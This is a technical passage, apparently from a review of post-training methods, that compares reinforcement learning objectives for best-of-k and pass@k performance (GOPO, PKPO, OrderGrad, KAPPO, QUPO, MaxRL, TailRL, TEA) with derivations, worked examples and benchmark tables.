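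Some of this speed may come from larger updates. With eight responses, GOPO's mean squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, and Choi and colleagues show that GOPO's KL divergence from the reference model grows faster. Larger advantages act like a lower β, so comparing the methods at equal training steps combines the effect of ranking with the effect of a weaker KL penalty. Rescaling GOPO's advantages to a mean square of 1, or comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, would separate these effects.

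### What rank advantages optimise

Gaussian GRPO uses the inverse CDF of a fixed normal distribution only to convert ranks into numbers. This function is not the quantile function of the policy's rewards, so the method does not maximise the median or any other quantile of those rewards.

The average of p is one half in every group, so training cannot increase it. The Gaussian advantages also always sum to zero, so a developer who wants to track progress has to use raw rewards or win rates against a fixed model.

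A response's GOPO advantage is four times the share of the other responses in its group that it beats, minus 2. For continuous rewards, the expected advantage of a response with reward r is therefore 4F(r) − 2, where F is the CDF of rewards under the current policy. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the average update is the gradient of four times the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. After the update, the new policy replaces the copy. In large groups, Gaussian GRPO works the same way, with z(F(r)) as the score. A reference-quantile reward instead uses the same CDF throughout training.

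Each small step can still improve the whole reward distribution. Suppose an update multiplies each response's probability by 1 plus a small multiple of its centred advantage. Higher-reward responses have larger advantages, so the share of responses above any reward threshold cannot fall, and neither can any reward quantile.

Together, these steps do not generally improve a fixed objective. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that win rates within a group sum to a constant, so no policy can raise their average, although GRPO still trains on them. They also show that when one response gains what the other loses in each comparison, the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective. This result applies to evenly spaced ranks such as GOPO's.

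A short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows why the result holds and extends it to Gaussian ranks. Suppose responses can be bad, mediocre or excellent, and score each one by the share of the policy's own responses that it beats, counting ties as half. When only two levels are present, the better one always scores exactly one half more than the other. Gradually replacing all the bad responses with mediocre ones therefore adds one half to the supposed objective, and then replacing the mediocre ones with excellent ones adds another half, for a total of 1. Replacing the bad responses directly with excellent ones adds only one half. Both routes start and end at the same policies, so a real objective would change by the same amount along each.

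With Gaussian ranks in groups of eight, each replacement adds 1.42 instead of one half, but the same contradiction arises. It also arises for GRPO, where each replacement adds 2.10, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between two reward levels. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the routes agree and the method follows the average reward. With only two reward levels there is no second route, so Davis and Recht can find an objective for right-or-wrong rewards.

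When rewards are noisy, training on ranks can cycle between responses. Suppose response A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Without a KL penalty, GOPO training that starts near A moves towards C, then towards B and then back towards A. All three responses average 5, so ordinary RLHF would not push the policy towards any of them. Changing A's 9 to 90 would raise its average to 32 but leave the win rates unchanged, so GOPO would still move from A to C.

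## Training for the expected best of k samples

A developer who plans to draw k responses to each prompt and keep the best can train directly for the expected reward of that best response, an objective called max@k. With right-or-wrong rewards, it becomes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Max@k is a fixed objective, unlike the rank advantages of the previous section. It weights the policy's reward quantile at level u by k·uᵏ⁻¹, which gives the best-of-k effective reward derived earlier.

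Ordinary training can work against this goal. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. They conclude that the model became more confident in some solutions and almost stopped producing other correct solutions that had been rare.

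### Estimating max@k from one group

Suppose a group of four responses has rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. We can estimate max@2 by averaging the higher reward in each of the six possible pairs. Those higher rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate is 0.583, compared with a mean reward of 0.375 for the group. The estimate is unbiased because each pair is a fair sample of two draws from the policy. Averaging over all six pairs also uses more of the information in the group than splitting it into two separate pairs.

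There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the n rewards from lowest to highest, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. Reward rᵢ is the highest in a subset of size k when the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 rewards below it, so the estimate is

Σᵢ C(i − 1, k − 1) · rᵢ / C(n, k).

In the example, the weights on the four sorted rewards are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. For right-or-wrong rewards with c correct answers out of n, the formula reduces to 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which has been a standard way to report pass@k since 2021. With three correct answers out of 16, the estimate of pass@4 is 61%. Subtracting the fourth power of the observed failure rate from one gives 56%, but this shortcut underestimates pass@4 on average.

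An unbiased estimate of pass@k requires a group of at least k responses, as Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in the success probability, while the expected value of any statistic computed from n right-or-wrong responses is a polynomial of degree at most n.

### Each sample's weight in the gradient

Walder and Karkhanis's method, PKPO, uses the same subsets to estimate the gradient. It multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by a weight. Without a baseline, the weight is the sum of the maxima of the subsets that contain the response, divided by the total number of subsets. For the response with reward 0.1, the three pairs have maxima of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, so the weight is 1.4/6, or about 0.233.

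| Reward | Mean objective | Max@2, no baseline | Max@2, PKPO baseline | Max@2, OrderGrad baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.092 | 0.233 | 0 | −0.117 |
| 0.2 | −0.058 | 0.233 | 0.017 | −0.117 |
| 0.3 | −0.025 | 0.250 | 0.050 | −0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.317 |

The mean objective in the table compares each reward with the average of the other three. For max@2 without a baseline, even the worst response gets a sizeable positive weight because it shares a pair with the best one. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that PKPO's basic estimator also takes positive steps on some incorrect answers, although it still raises pass@k on average. Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization (RSPO), also from 2025, targets the same problem, which the RSPO paper calls hitchhiking. The method uses a formula for the probability that a given response is the best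 of k draws, and the paper derives unbiased gradients for pass@k and max@k.

PKPO removes most of this noise with a baseline. For each subset containing a response, it subtracts the highest reward among the other k − 1 members from the subset's highest reward, which leaves the amount by which the response raises the maximum. The response with reward 0.9 raises the maximum of its three pairs by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so its weight is 2.1/6 = 0.35. The response with reward 0.1 gets a weight of zero, as does any incorrect answer when rewards are right-or-wrong. The subtracted amount does not depend on the response being weighted, so the gradient stays unbiased. Tang and colleagues had used this baseline earlier in 2025 for the case n = k, where the group has only one subset of size k.

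OrderGrad, the method of Parmas and colleagues, subtracts the max@k estimate computed from the rest of the group, which requires k to be smaller than n. Its weights sum to zero in every group. PKPO's weights are never negative, so each of its updates raises the probability of the sampled responses even when they are ordinary. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) also aims to stabilise training, using an estimator whose expected advantage is zero.

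However, zero-sum weights do not guarantee less noise. Take a model that answers a question correctly half the time and has a single parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer. For n = 4 and k = 2, the gradient averages 0.25 with any of the three weightings. Its variance is 0.073 without a baseline, 0.042 with OrderGrad's and 0.010 with PKPO's. At a success rate of 10%, the variances are 0.061, 0.052 and 0.051, so neither baseline helps much when correct answers are rare. As with other methods that compare answers to the same question, a group with no correct answer provides no training signal.

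Computing the weights takes very little time compared with generating n responses to each prompt. PKPO takes on the order of k + n log n steps, and OrderGrad processes about 10,000 rewards in a millisecond.

### Reusing samples from an older policy

Many training systems make several updates from one batch, so the responses come from a slightly older policy. To correct for this, Bagirov and colleagues multiply each subset's maximum by the product of its members' probability ratios. A response's ratio is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. The exact estimator is unbiased, but they describe it as exponentially hard to compute. They therefore assume that every ratio is close to one and replace the product with one plus the sum of the ratios' deviations from one, which introduces some bias.

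The approximation is accurate only when the policy has barely changed. With k = 8 and every ratio at 1.02, it gives 1.16 instead of 1.17, but with every ratio at 1.1 it gives 1.8 instead of 2.14. It also seems unnecessary for saving computation, because after sorting the rewards, a program can build up the required sums of products one response at a time, in roughly n²k steps. Exact products could still be very noisy for large k, which may be a better reason to avoid them.

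Bagirov and colleagues report gains in max@k of up to 3.7 percentage points over their baselines on coding tasks. They optimise graded rewards because training with GRPO on a reward given only for passing every test cut pass@1 on CodeContests from 21.1% to 9.2% and pass@128 from 54.1% to 22.7%.

### Rewarding more than the single best response

OrderGrad accepts any weighting of the k sorted rewards. Parmas and colleagues get their main results with Top2@4, the average of the best two rewards in a group of four. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, Top2@4 still rewards a second correct answer. If the failure rate is q, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the success probability is 4q³ under best-of-four and 6q² − 4q³ under Top2@4. These derivatives are 0.5 and 1.0 on a question that the model fails half the time, and 2.9 and 1.9 on one it fails 90% of the time.

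They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with verifiable rewards and sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in five benchmarks. The table shows Top2@4's lead in percentage points.

| Comparison | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, against best-of-four training | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| pass@256, against best-of-four training | 2.6 | about level |
| pass@256, against GRPO | 9.2 | 2.2 |

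Top2@4 improved single answers without reducing coverage. Raising the group size in the objective from four to six, while still averaging the top two, lowered pass@1 and raised pass@256.

Different parts of the ranking can also carry different rewards. In another run, Parmas and colleagues rewarded correctness in the best two of four responses and penalised length in the longest two. This shortened the answers considerably and kept pass@k close to that of Top2@4 alone. GRPO with a length penalty on every response collapsed into short outputs and performed poorly. The two runs used different penalty formulas, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to ranking alone.

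### How pass@k moves effort to hard questions

On one right-or-wrong question, a higher success probability p raises pass@1 and pass@k together. A trade-off between them can arise only when a policy has to divide its effort among questions. Matrenok and colleagues show how the KL-penalised optimum makes that division. For pass@k, the general fixed-point condition reduces to one equation for the optimal success probability p*:

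log[p*/(1 − p*)] − log[p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] = k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹/β.

Here p_ref is the reference model's success rate. The right side increases with p_ref's distance below certainty only through p*, and the left side rises with p*, so there is exactly one solution. Under the mean objective, the right side is simply 1/β. Training for pass@k therefore has the same optimum as ordinary RLHF with a separate penalty for each prompt,

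β_eff = β/[k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹].

With β = 0.5 and k = 4, the mean objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², about 7.4, on every question. The pass@4 objective multiplies them by 32 when the reference success rate is 1%, but by only 1.6 when it is 50%.

| Reference success rate | Optimum for the mean | Optimum for pass@4 | β_eff under pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 24.4% | 0.29 |
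| 10% | 45.1% | 39.5% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 61.3% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% | 128 |

On a test with equal numbers of these four kinds of question, the policy trained for the mean would answer 60% correctly on the first try, and the one trained for pass@4 would answer 54%. With four tries, the mean policy would get at least one correct answer on 79% of questions, and the pass@4 policy on 88%. Both policies have almost the same average KL divergence from the reference, 0.22 and 0.23 nats, so the difference comes from how they distribute it across questions. At these settings, training for pass@4 gives higher first-try accuracy than training for the mean on questions with a reference success rate below 7.4%, and lower accuracy above that rate.

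A rise in success rate from 90% to 100% increases the mean objective as much as one from 0% to 10%, and is often easier for a language model to achieve. *POPE* (2026) uses the term "ray interference" for a related training problem, where progress on problems a model can already solve competes with progress on new ones. Pass@k gives more weight to new problems, but it doesn't help with a question the reference model never solves. A policy with finite KL divergence from the reference model never solves it either, so the optimum on that question is the reference model itself.

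### Getting the effect from single-sample training

Pass@k only changes the penalty for each prompt, so an algorithm that doesn't use groups of samples can optimise it. KAPPO, by Matrenok and colleagues, is based on this idea. Before training, a developer samples 30 reference answers per prompt, estimates p_ref from them and solves the equation for p*. An ordinary algorithm then trains the policy with either β_eff as the penalty or k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹ as a multiplier on the reward. The multiplier stays fixed during training, whereas PKPO's weights change with the policy's current success rate.

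DPO can use the adjusted penalty directly. The multiplier suits A\*PO, a regression method that needs one new answer per prompt. A\*PO resembles QRPO but uses the raw reward. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels a multiplier shared by the whole group, so for right-or-wrong rewards the developer has to apply the multiplier after that division.

Matrenok and colleagues compared KAPPO, applied to A\*PO, with PKPO on the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In each pair of scores below, KAPPO's comes first.

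| Model and training k | pass@1 | pass@k for the training k | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, k = 2 | 65.3%, 66.1% | 77.0%, 77.4% | 92.2%, 92.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, k = 4 | 64.5%, 64.3% | 84.4%, 83.9% | 92.5%, 92.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, k = 2 | 57.3%, 59.9% | 70.5%, 70.8% | 89.4%, 88.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, k = 4 | 57.2%, 57.9% | 78.6%, 78.7% | 88.3%, 89.2% |

The methods score within half a point of each other on the metric they were trained for. But PKPO drew only k answers per prompt, the smallest number it allows, which gives it only one subset of size k and the noisiest gradient. It might have done better with more answers per prompt, though that would take more compute.

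KAPPO's saving also depends on how often a developer reuses the reference answers. Each KAPPO run generated 128,000 answers during training, compared with 256,000 for PKPO at k = 2 and 512,000 at k = 4. Calibration added another 225,000, so a single KAPPO run at k = 2 generates more answers in total than PKPO. But the calibration answers took only about half an hour to generate, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run, and can be reused in every later run with the same model and prompts.

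Thirty answers are too few to measure a very low success rate. A question with a true rate of 1% has a 74% chance of showing no successes, and KAPPO then gives it the largest possible multiplier, k. This matters more at the small penalties used in practice. With k = 4 and β = 0.001, the top of the range tried with A\*PO in mathematics, the correct multiplier for such a question is about 0.007, so a correct answer gets about 600 times too much weight. Matrenok and colleagues analyse this error at β = 0.1, where the gap between the two multipliers is far smaller.

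With a penalty as small as β = 0.001, if the reference model solves a question only 1% of the time, the optimal success rate on it is nearly 100% for the mean and 88% for pass@4. Training probably stops well before reaching either rate, so the formula is a better guide to how the objectives distribute pressure across questions than to the success rates a run will achieve.

### Graded rewards

With more than two reward levels, one multiplier per prompt is not enough to find the exact optimum, which requires the whole reference reward distribution. The reward transformation is then the effective reward computed at the optimum, which Matrenok and colleagues reconstruct numerically, as described earlier, but have not yet tested in training.

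Their experiments instead use each response's reference quantile as its reward, which gives an explicit solution. Let G(v) be the share of the trained policy's responses with a reference quantile of at most v. For continuous rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a response at quantile v by

C + G(v)ᵏ/β,

where the constant C makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5 and k = 4, C is about 0.76. The worst response keeps 76% of its original probability and the best becomes 2.8 times as likely. Training for the average quantile with the same β leaves the worst response with 31% of its probability and multiplies that of the best by 2.3. As in the earlier three-reward example, the best-of-k objective removes fewer poor responses than the mean does.

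The transformation depends only on k, β and the quantile, so the same table works for every prompt. Its weakness is the estimation error at high quantiles described earlier. With k = 4, β = 0.1 and 30 samples, the transformed reward of a response at the 90th percentile has a standard deviation equal to 18% of the full range. The formula also assumes no ties, but the experiments used the share of tests passed as the reward, which often produces ties.

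Matrenok and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on LeetCode problems with this reward and tested it on the hard part of LiveCodeBench, a newer set of competition problems. Training with k = 1 usually gave the largest gain for a single program, but the untrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew. Training with k = 2 or 4 gave a slightly smaller single-program gain but stayed ahead of the untrained model when more attempts were allowed. They found the same pattern on AIME 2026 mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

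### The cost to single answers

Many users see only one response, so a loss in pass@1 is a serious objection to training for pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis measured the loss on two models from 2024, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 16 answers per prompt and three random seeds. They tested coding on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and also used an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles. In each pair of results, the first is from training for pass@1 and the second is from training for pass@8.

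| Model and task | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.2%, 20.7% | 42.6%, 48.4% |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2%, 48.6% | 56.8%, 61.9% |
| Gemma, coding | 37.7%, 35.8% | 61.0%, 71.9% |
| Llama, coding | 67.4%, 63.6% | 72.8%, 79.3% |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0%, 26.7% | 8.2%, 44.5% |
| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3%, 29.7% | 8.0%, 43.1% |

On mathematics and coding, training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 lowers pass@1 by about 1.5 to 4 points and raises pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. On the puzzles, it raises both by a wide margin because training for pass@1 makes little progress. Gemma solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once during training for pass@1, and 84% during training for pass@8. This fits the closed-form result, in which training for pass@k produces better single answers on questions the model rarely solves.

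Small differences in these scores may not be reliable. For any fixed model, a second attempt must add at least as much to pass@k as a third or fourth. But after pass@1 training, Llama's coding scores rise by 0.07 points from one attempt to two and by 1.77 points from two to four. This could be due to noise, since the standard errors are about 0.7 points, or to taking the scores from different checkpoints.

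A larger k does not always improve coverage. In the comparison by Matrenok and colleagues, raising PKPO's k from 2 to 4 lowered pass@1 by 1.8 points on OLMo and 1.9 on Qwen, while pass@16 fell by 0.1 points on OLMo and rose by 0.5 on Qwen. Noise is one likely reason. Walder and Karkhanis found that the method of Tang and colleagues, which sets k to the group size of 16, optimises pass@16 directly but reached only 44.8% on that metric with Gemma on MATH, compared with 48.4% for PKPO at k = 8.

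Changing k during training may avoid much of the loss in pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it at every larger number of attempts they measured. Top2@4 is another compromise, with higher pass@1 than best-of-four training on both models tested.

All of these language-model experiments used verifiable rewards from answer checkers or program tests rather than a learned reward model.

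## Objectives that cover many sampling budgets

Training for the best of k samples requires choosing k, but the same model may give one user a single sample and another the best of 128. Wang and Ying measured image generators across this range of budgets, before and after reinforcement learning. They found that training can improve a model's single samples while making its best of 128 worse.

### Gains at one sample that reverse at 128

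The main experiment starts from SD3.5-M, an open image generator, and compares four published ways of training it with reinforcement learning. One of them, FlowGRPO, adapts GRPO to image generators. The training prompts come from GenEval and specify particular objects, colours and counts, and an object detector supplies the reward. The test prompts come from GenEval2 and combine more of these requirements. A vision-language model answers a question about each requirement, and the image's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answers.

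With one image per prompt, the official FlowGRPO model scores 0.235 and the base model 0.180. FlowGRPO still leads with 16 images, but the base model is slightly ahead with 32, and with 128 it scores 0.685 to FlowGRPO's 0.666. The other three methods also start ahead of the base model and end behind it.

Wang and Ying describe such changes with the quantile lift ΔQ(u), which is the trained model's reward quantile minus the base model's at the same level u, averaged over prompts. Best-of-N weights the quantile at level u by N·uᴺ⁻¹, so the trained model's lead with N samples is

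A_N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du.

Suppose training raises every quantile below u = 0.95 by 0.10 and lowers every quantile above it by 0.05. The lead with N samples is then 0.15 × 0.95ᴺ − 0.05. It falls from 0.093 at N = 1 to 0.016 at N = 16, turns negative at N = 22 and reaches −0.050 at N = 128. The measured lift on GenEval2 is also positive for typical images and negative in the upper tail. The formula is an identity, so it shows where the loss occurs but not why training causes it.

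Two other tasks showed no reversal. When the reward measured how accurately an image reproduced requested text, the trained models stayed ahead at every budget, but their lead shrank as scores approached the maximum. In the task closest to RLHF of the three, the reward was PickScore, a learned model of human preferences. There the lead stayed roughly constant up to 128 images, even though a different preference model scored the test images.

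On GenEval2, the reversal was clearest for complex prompts. With nine or ten requirements, training hardly changed single-image scores, and all four methods fell behind the base model at 128 images. The reversal also appeared when one vision-language model selected the images and another scored them. Stopping training earlier did not prevent it. An earlier FlowGRPO checkpoint fell behind the base model at only four images and scored below the finished FlowGRPO models at every budget.

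### QUPO

Wang and Ying's remedy, Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), maximises a weighted sum of best-of-k objectives:

Σ_{k=1}^{T} k^α · B_k,

where B_k is the expected best reward among k samples. T is the largest budget in the sum, and α controls how the weight changes with k. Setting T = 1 gives the mean. The corresponding weight on the quantile at level u is Σ k^(1+α)·uᵏ⁻¹. With the main settings for SD3.5-M, T = 16 and α = −0.5, the weight at the top of the distribution is 44 times the weight at the bottom.

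For each k, QUPO subtracts the same baseline as OrderGrad. It then multiplies each resulting advantage by k^(1+α) and adds them up. The table compares the result on GenEval2 with a run that kept only the best-of-16 term.

| Images per prompt | Base model | FlowGRPO | Best-of-16 only | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.191 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 | 0.435 | 0.462 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.533 |
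| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.582 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

QUPO beats the best-of-16 run even with 16 images, the budget that run was trained for. The best-of-16 run also did worse on its training task, with a GenEval score of 0.75 against 0.88 for QUPO, so the smaller budgets in QUPO's mixture probably speed up learning.

At large budgets, QUPO mostly preserves the base model's upper tail rather than extending it. On ConceptMix, another benchmark of complex prompts, the best of 128 samples scores 0.856 for QUPO, 0.854 for the base model and 0.823 for FlowGRPO. On BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images, the best of 64 samples scores 0.718 for QUPO, 0.717 for the base model and 0.689 after standard training.

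A run with T = 1 scored 0.207 with one image and 0.673 with 128, so it also ended behind the base model. QUPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so that step in GRPO cannot be the only cause of the reversal. The effect of α is harder to isolate because a larger α also makes the advantages larger. When Wang and Ying held the coefficients' total fixed, raising α from −1 to 0 lowered the single-image score from 0.219 to 0.205 and raised the best-of-128 score from 0.692 to 0.701. At α = −0.5, fixing this total lowered the single-image score from 0.229 to 0.209 and left the best-of-128 score at 0.700. Much of QUPO's single-image gain over the base model therefore depends on the size of its advantages, not only on how it weights the budgets.

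### MaxRL for right-or-wrong rewards

QUPO leaves the weights to the developer, whereas Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, obtain them from a logarithm. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, ordinary training maximises p, and their method, MaxRL, maximises log p. The logarithm has the series

log p = −Σ_{k≥1} (1 − p)ᵏ/k.

Each (1 − p)ᵏ equals 1 − pass@k, so the gradient of log p is the sum of the gradients of pass@k, each multiplied by 1/k.

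To estimate this gradient, MaxRL draws N answers and averages ∇log π over the correct ones. Each of K correct answers has a weight of 1/K, instead of the 1/N of ordinary training. A group with no correct answer contributes nothing. At least one answer is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the average of ∇log π over correct answers is ∇p/p, so the expected update is

[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p · ∇p.

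This is exactly the sum of the first N terms of the series. Drawing more answers therefore reduces noise and also moves the objective from p at N = 1 towards log p. If only one of 16 answers is correct, it gets 16 times the weight it would have in ordinary training. If eight of the 16 are correct, each gets twice the ordinary weight.

Tajwar and colleagues tested the approximation on ImageNet by rewarding a network for guessing each image's label correctly. Standard supervised training maximises log p exactly on this task, so it provides a benchmark. With enough guesses per image, MaxRL closely followed supervised training, while REINFORCE with 1,024 guesses made little progress from a low starting accuracy. On reasoning tasks with a perfect checker, they report that sampling is up to 20 times as efficient after MaxRL training as after GRPO training.

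### TailRL for graded rewards

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to graded rewards by treating every reward threshold as a separate right-or-wrong test. For rewards between 0 and 1, TailRL maximises

J = ∫₀¹ log P(r > τ) dτ,

the average log-probability of exceeding a threshold τ drawn uniformly from the reward range. Without the logarithm, the integral would be the mean reward.

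The same series links J to best-of-k. P(r > τ) equals 1 − F(τ), so its logarithm is −Σ F(τ)ᵏ/k. F(τ)ᵏ is the CDF of the best of k samples, so its integral over τ is 1 − B_k. Therefore

J = Σ_{k≥1} (B_k − 1)/k,

and the gradient of J is the sum of the best-of-k gradients, each multiplied by 1/k. When rewards are only 0 or 1, P(r > τ) is the success probability p at every threshold below 1, so J reduces to log p and TailRL to MaxRL.

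The weight at quantile level u is Σ uᵏ⁻¹ = 1/(1 − u). This is 10 at the 90th percentile and 100 at the 99th, and its total over all levels is infinite. So if no response to a prompt can score above 0.95, the full objective J is minus infinity for every policy. In practice, a group of N samples estimates only the first N terms, which caps the weight at N. This truncated objective is QUPO with α = −1, so the scores above for that setting are effectively TailRL's.

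TailRL's sample weights come from dividing each stretch of the reward scale equally among the responses that score above it. With rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, all four responses share the stretch up to 0.1, so each gets 0.1/4 = 0.025. Three share the next 0.1, adding 0.033 to each of their weights, and two share the 0.1 after that, adding 0.05 to each. The best response alone gets the remaining 0.6.

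| Reward | Mean, no baseline | TailRL, no baseline | TailRL, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | −0.167 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.108 | −0.117 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.708 | 0.483 |

Before centring, TailRL's weights always add up to the highest reward in the group. The best response gets 79% of the total here, compared with 60% under the mean. Training centres the weights by subtracting the group average from each one. The centred weights equal the sum of OrderGrad's weights for k = 1, 2 and 3, multiplied by 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively, so centring drops the k = 4 term.

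TailRL has no α to choose, but it depends on the reward scale. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that drawing thresholds from another distribution that covers the whole range is equivalent to using TailRL on rescaled rewards. A developer who stretches the top of the scale therefore puts more weight on excellent responses.

### Four tests of TailRL

All four tests of TailRL used rewards that a program can compute. They compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, and two also included PKPO. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it subtracts the average reward of the other responses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

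In the first test, the model drew a box around an object in a photograph, and the reward was the overlap between the drawn and true boxes. TailRL trained with 16 samples per image beat GRPO and RLOO trained with 1,024 on three measures: average overlap, the share of boxes that overlapped the true one by more than half, and the best overlap among 1,024 boxes. When TailRL was also trained with 1,024 samples, it matched PKPO on the best of 1,024 and had a clearly higher average overlap. A version that computed the objective exactly did about as well as supervised training on the true coordinates.

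In the maze test, a model wrote out a path through a 17 × 17 maze and earned partial credit for getting closer to the goal. The starting models found a shortest path between 0.01% and about 1% of the time. With 16 samples per maze, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the weakest starting models, but TailRL learned from them. The gap was smaller for stronger starting models.

For the third test, Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to click on the right part of a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO had similar accuracy with one attempt on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark for this task. But TailRL matched RLOO's success rate at 1,024 attempts with eight attempts for the smaller model and four for the larger. RLOO's policies had evidently become so repetitive that further attempts added little.

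In the last test, Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite C++ programs to run faster. The reward was the speedup if the rewrite was correct and zero if it was wrong, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

| After training | Mean reward | Average best speedup in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | just below 1 | 0.98 |
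| RLOO | just below 1 | 0.96 |
| TailRL | 2.92 | 7.7 |

GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, and more than 98% of their programs were correct. TailRL produced more wrong programs, but its mean reward was almost three times as high. GRPO and RLOO are meant to maximise mean reward, so they had stalled at a poor solution. TailRL did better here because it learned from rare successes before copying displaced them. The comparison stopped after one pass through the data, when TailRL was still improving.

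### Extrapolating from a small group

An unbiased estimate of best-of-128 needs at least 128 samples per prompt, which takes a lot of compute when training covers thousands of prompts. In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) avoid this requirement by assuming that the upper tail of each prompt's rewards is Gaussian. They estimate the tail's shape from a small group of samples, then use the Gaussian assumption to extrapolate to best-of-128.

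Their method, Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), takes the top quarter of the rewards in a group and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N is then approximately μ + cσ, where c depends on N. For a standard normal distribution, the top quarter has a mean of 1.27 and a standard deviation of 0.49, and the expected best of 128 draws is 2.59. So c = (2.59 − 1.27)/0.49, or about 2.7. The gradient of μ + cσ gives a response with reward r in the top quarter the weight

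4 · [(r − q) + (c/2σ) · ((r − μ)² − (q − μ)²)],

where q is the lowest reward in the top quarter. Responses below q get zero.

The second term rewards spread within the top quarter, so it is negative for responses just above q. If rewards are Gaussian and N = 128, the total weight is positive only for responses more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, about the top 7%. In training, TEA replaces negative weights with zero and then subtracts the group average. In a typical group of 64, about four responses end up with positive advantages, and the rest all get the same small negative advantage. Li and colleagues prove that the bias of the original formula shrinks as the group grows, but their proof does not cover these two changes to the weights. They also tested a version with smaller theoretical bias, which did slightly worse than TEA at every budget in the main experiment.

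These experiments used a learned reward model, which is unusual in work on best-of-N training. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on UltraFeedback instructions, with 64 responses per prompt. The same 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses during training and the trained model's answers to 250 new prompts.

| Training method | One sample | Best of 16 | Best of 128 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
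| Mean-centred rewards | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| Standardised rewards (GRPO) | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| Strongest other best-of-N method at 128 | −1.45 | 8.55 | 12.51 | 13.54 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 | 14.75 |

Li and colleagues use the name GRPO for the first row, which only subtracts the group mean. TEA leads it by 1.57 points at 128 samples, but ordinary GRPO, in the second row, closes 62% of that gap. Ordinary GRPO also beats the strongest other method designed for best-of-N. The methods all use β = 0.1 but produce advantages of different sizes, so some of the differences in results probably reflect how strongly the KL penalty constrained each policy.

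DeepSeek-v4 Pro, a language model acting as judge, compared the responses each method produced with best-of-128 selection. It preferred TEA's response to that of mean-centred training on 152 of 250 prompts, and to GRPO's on 136, which could be chance. Most of the further tests, with other base models, data and reward models, compare TEA only with mean-centred training. TEA led in all of them, including one with 16 training samples per prompt, where its best-of-512 score was 0.87 points higher.

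Comparing gradients gives more direct evidence for the estimator. Li and colleagues computed a best-of-128 gradient from 512 stored responses per prompt and measured how closely each method's gradient matched its direction, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 16 samples, TEA scored 0.50, the best alternative 0.44 and mean-centred training 0.15. With 64 samples, the scores were 0.76, 0.60 and 0.18.

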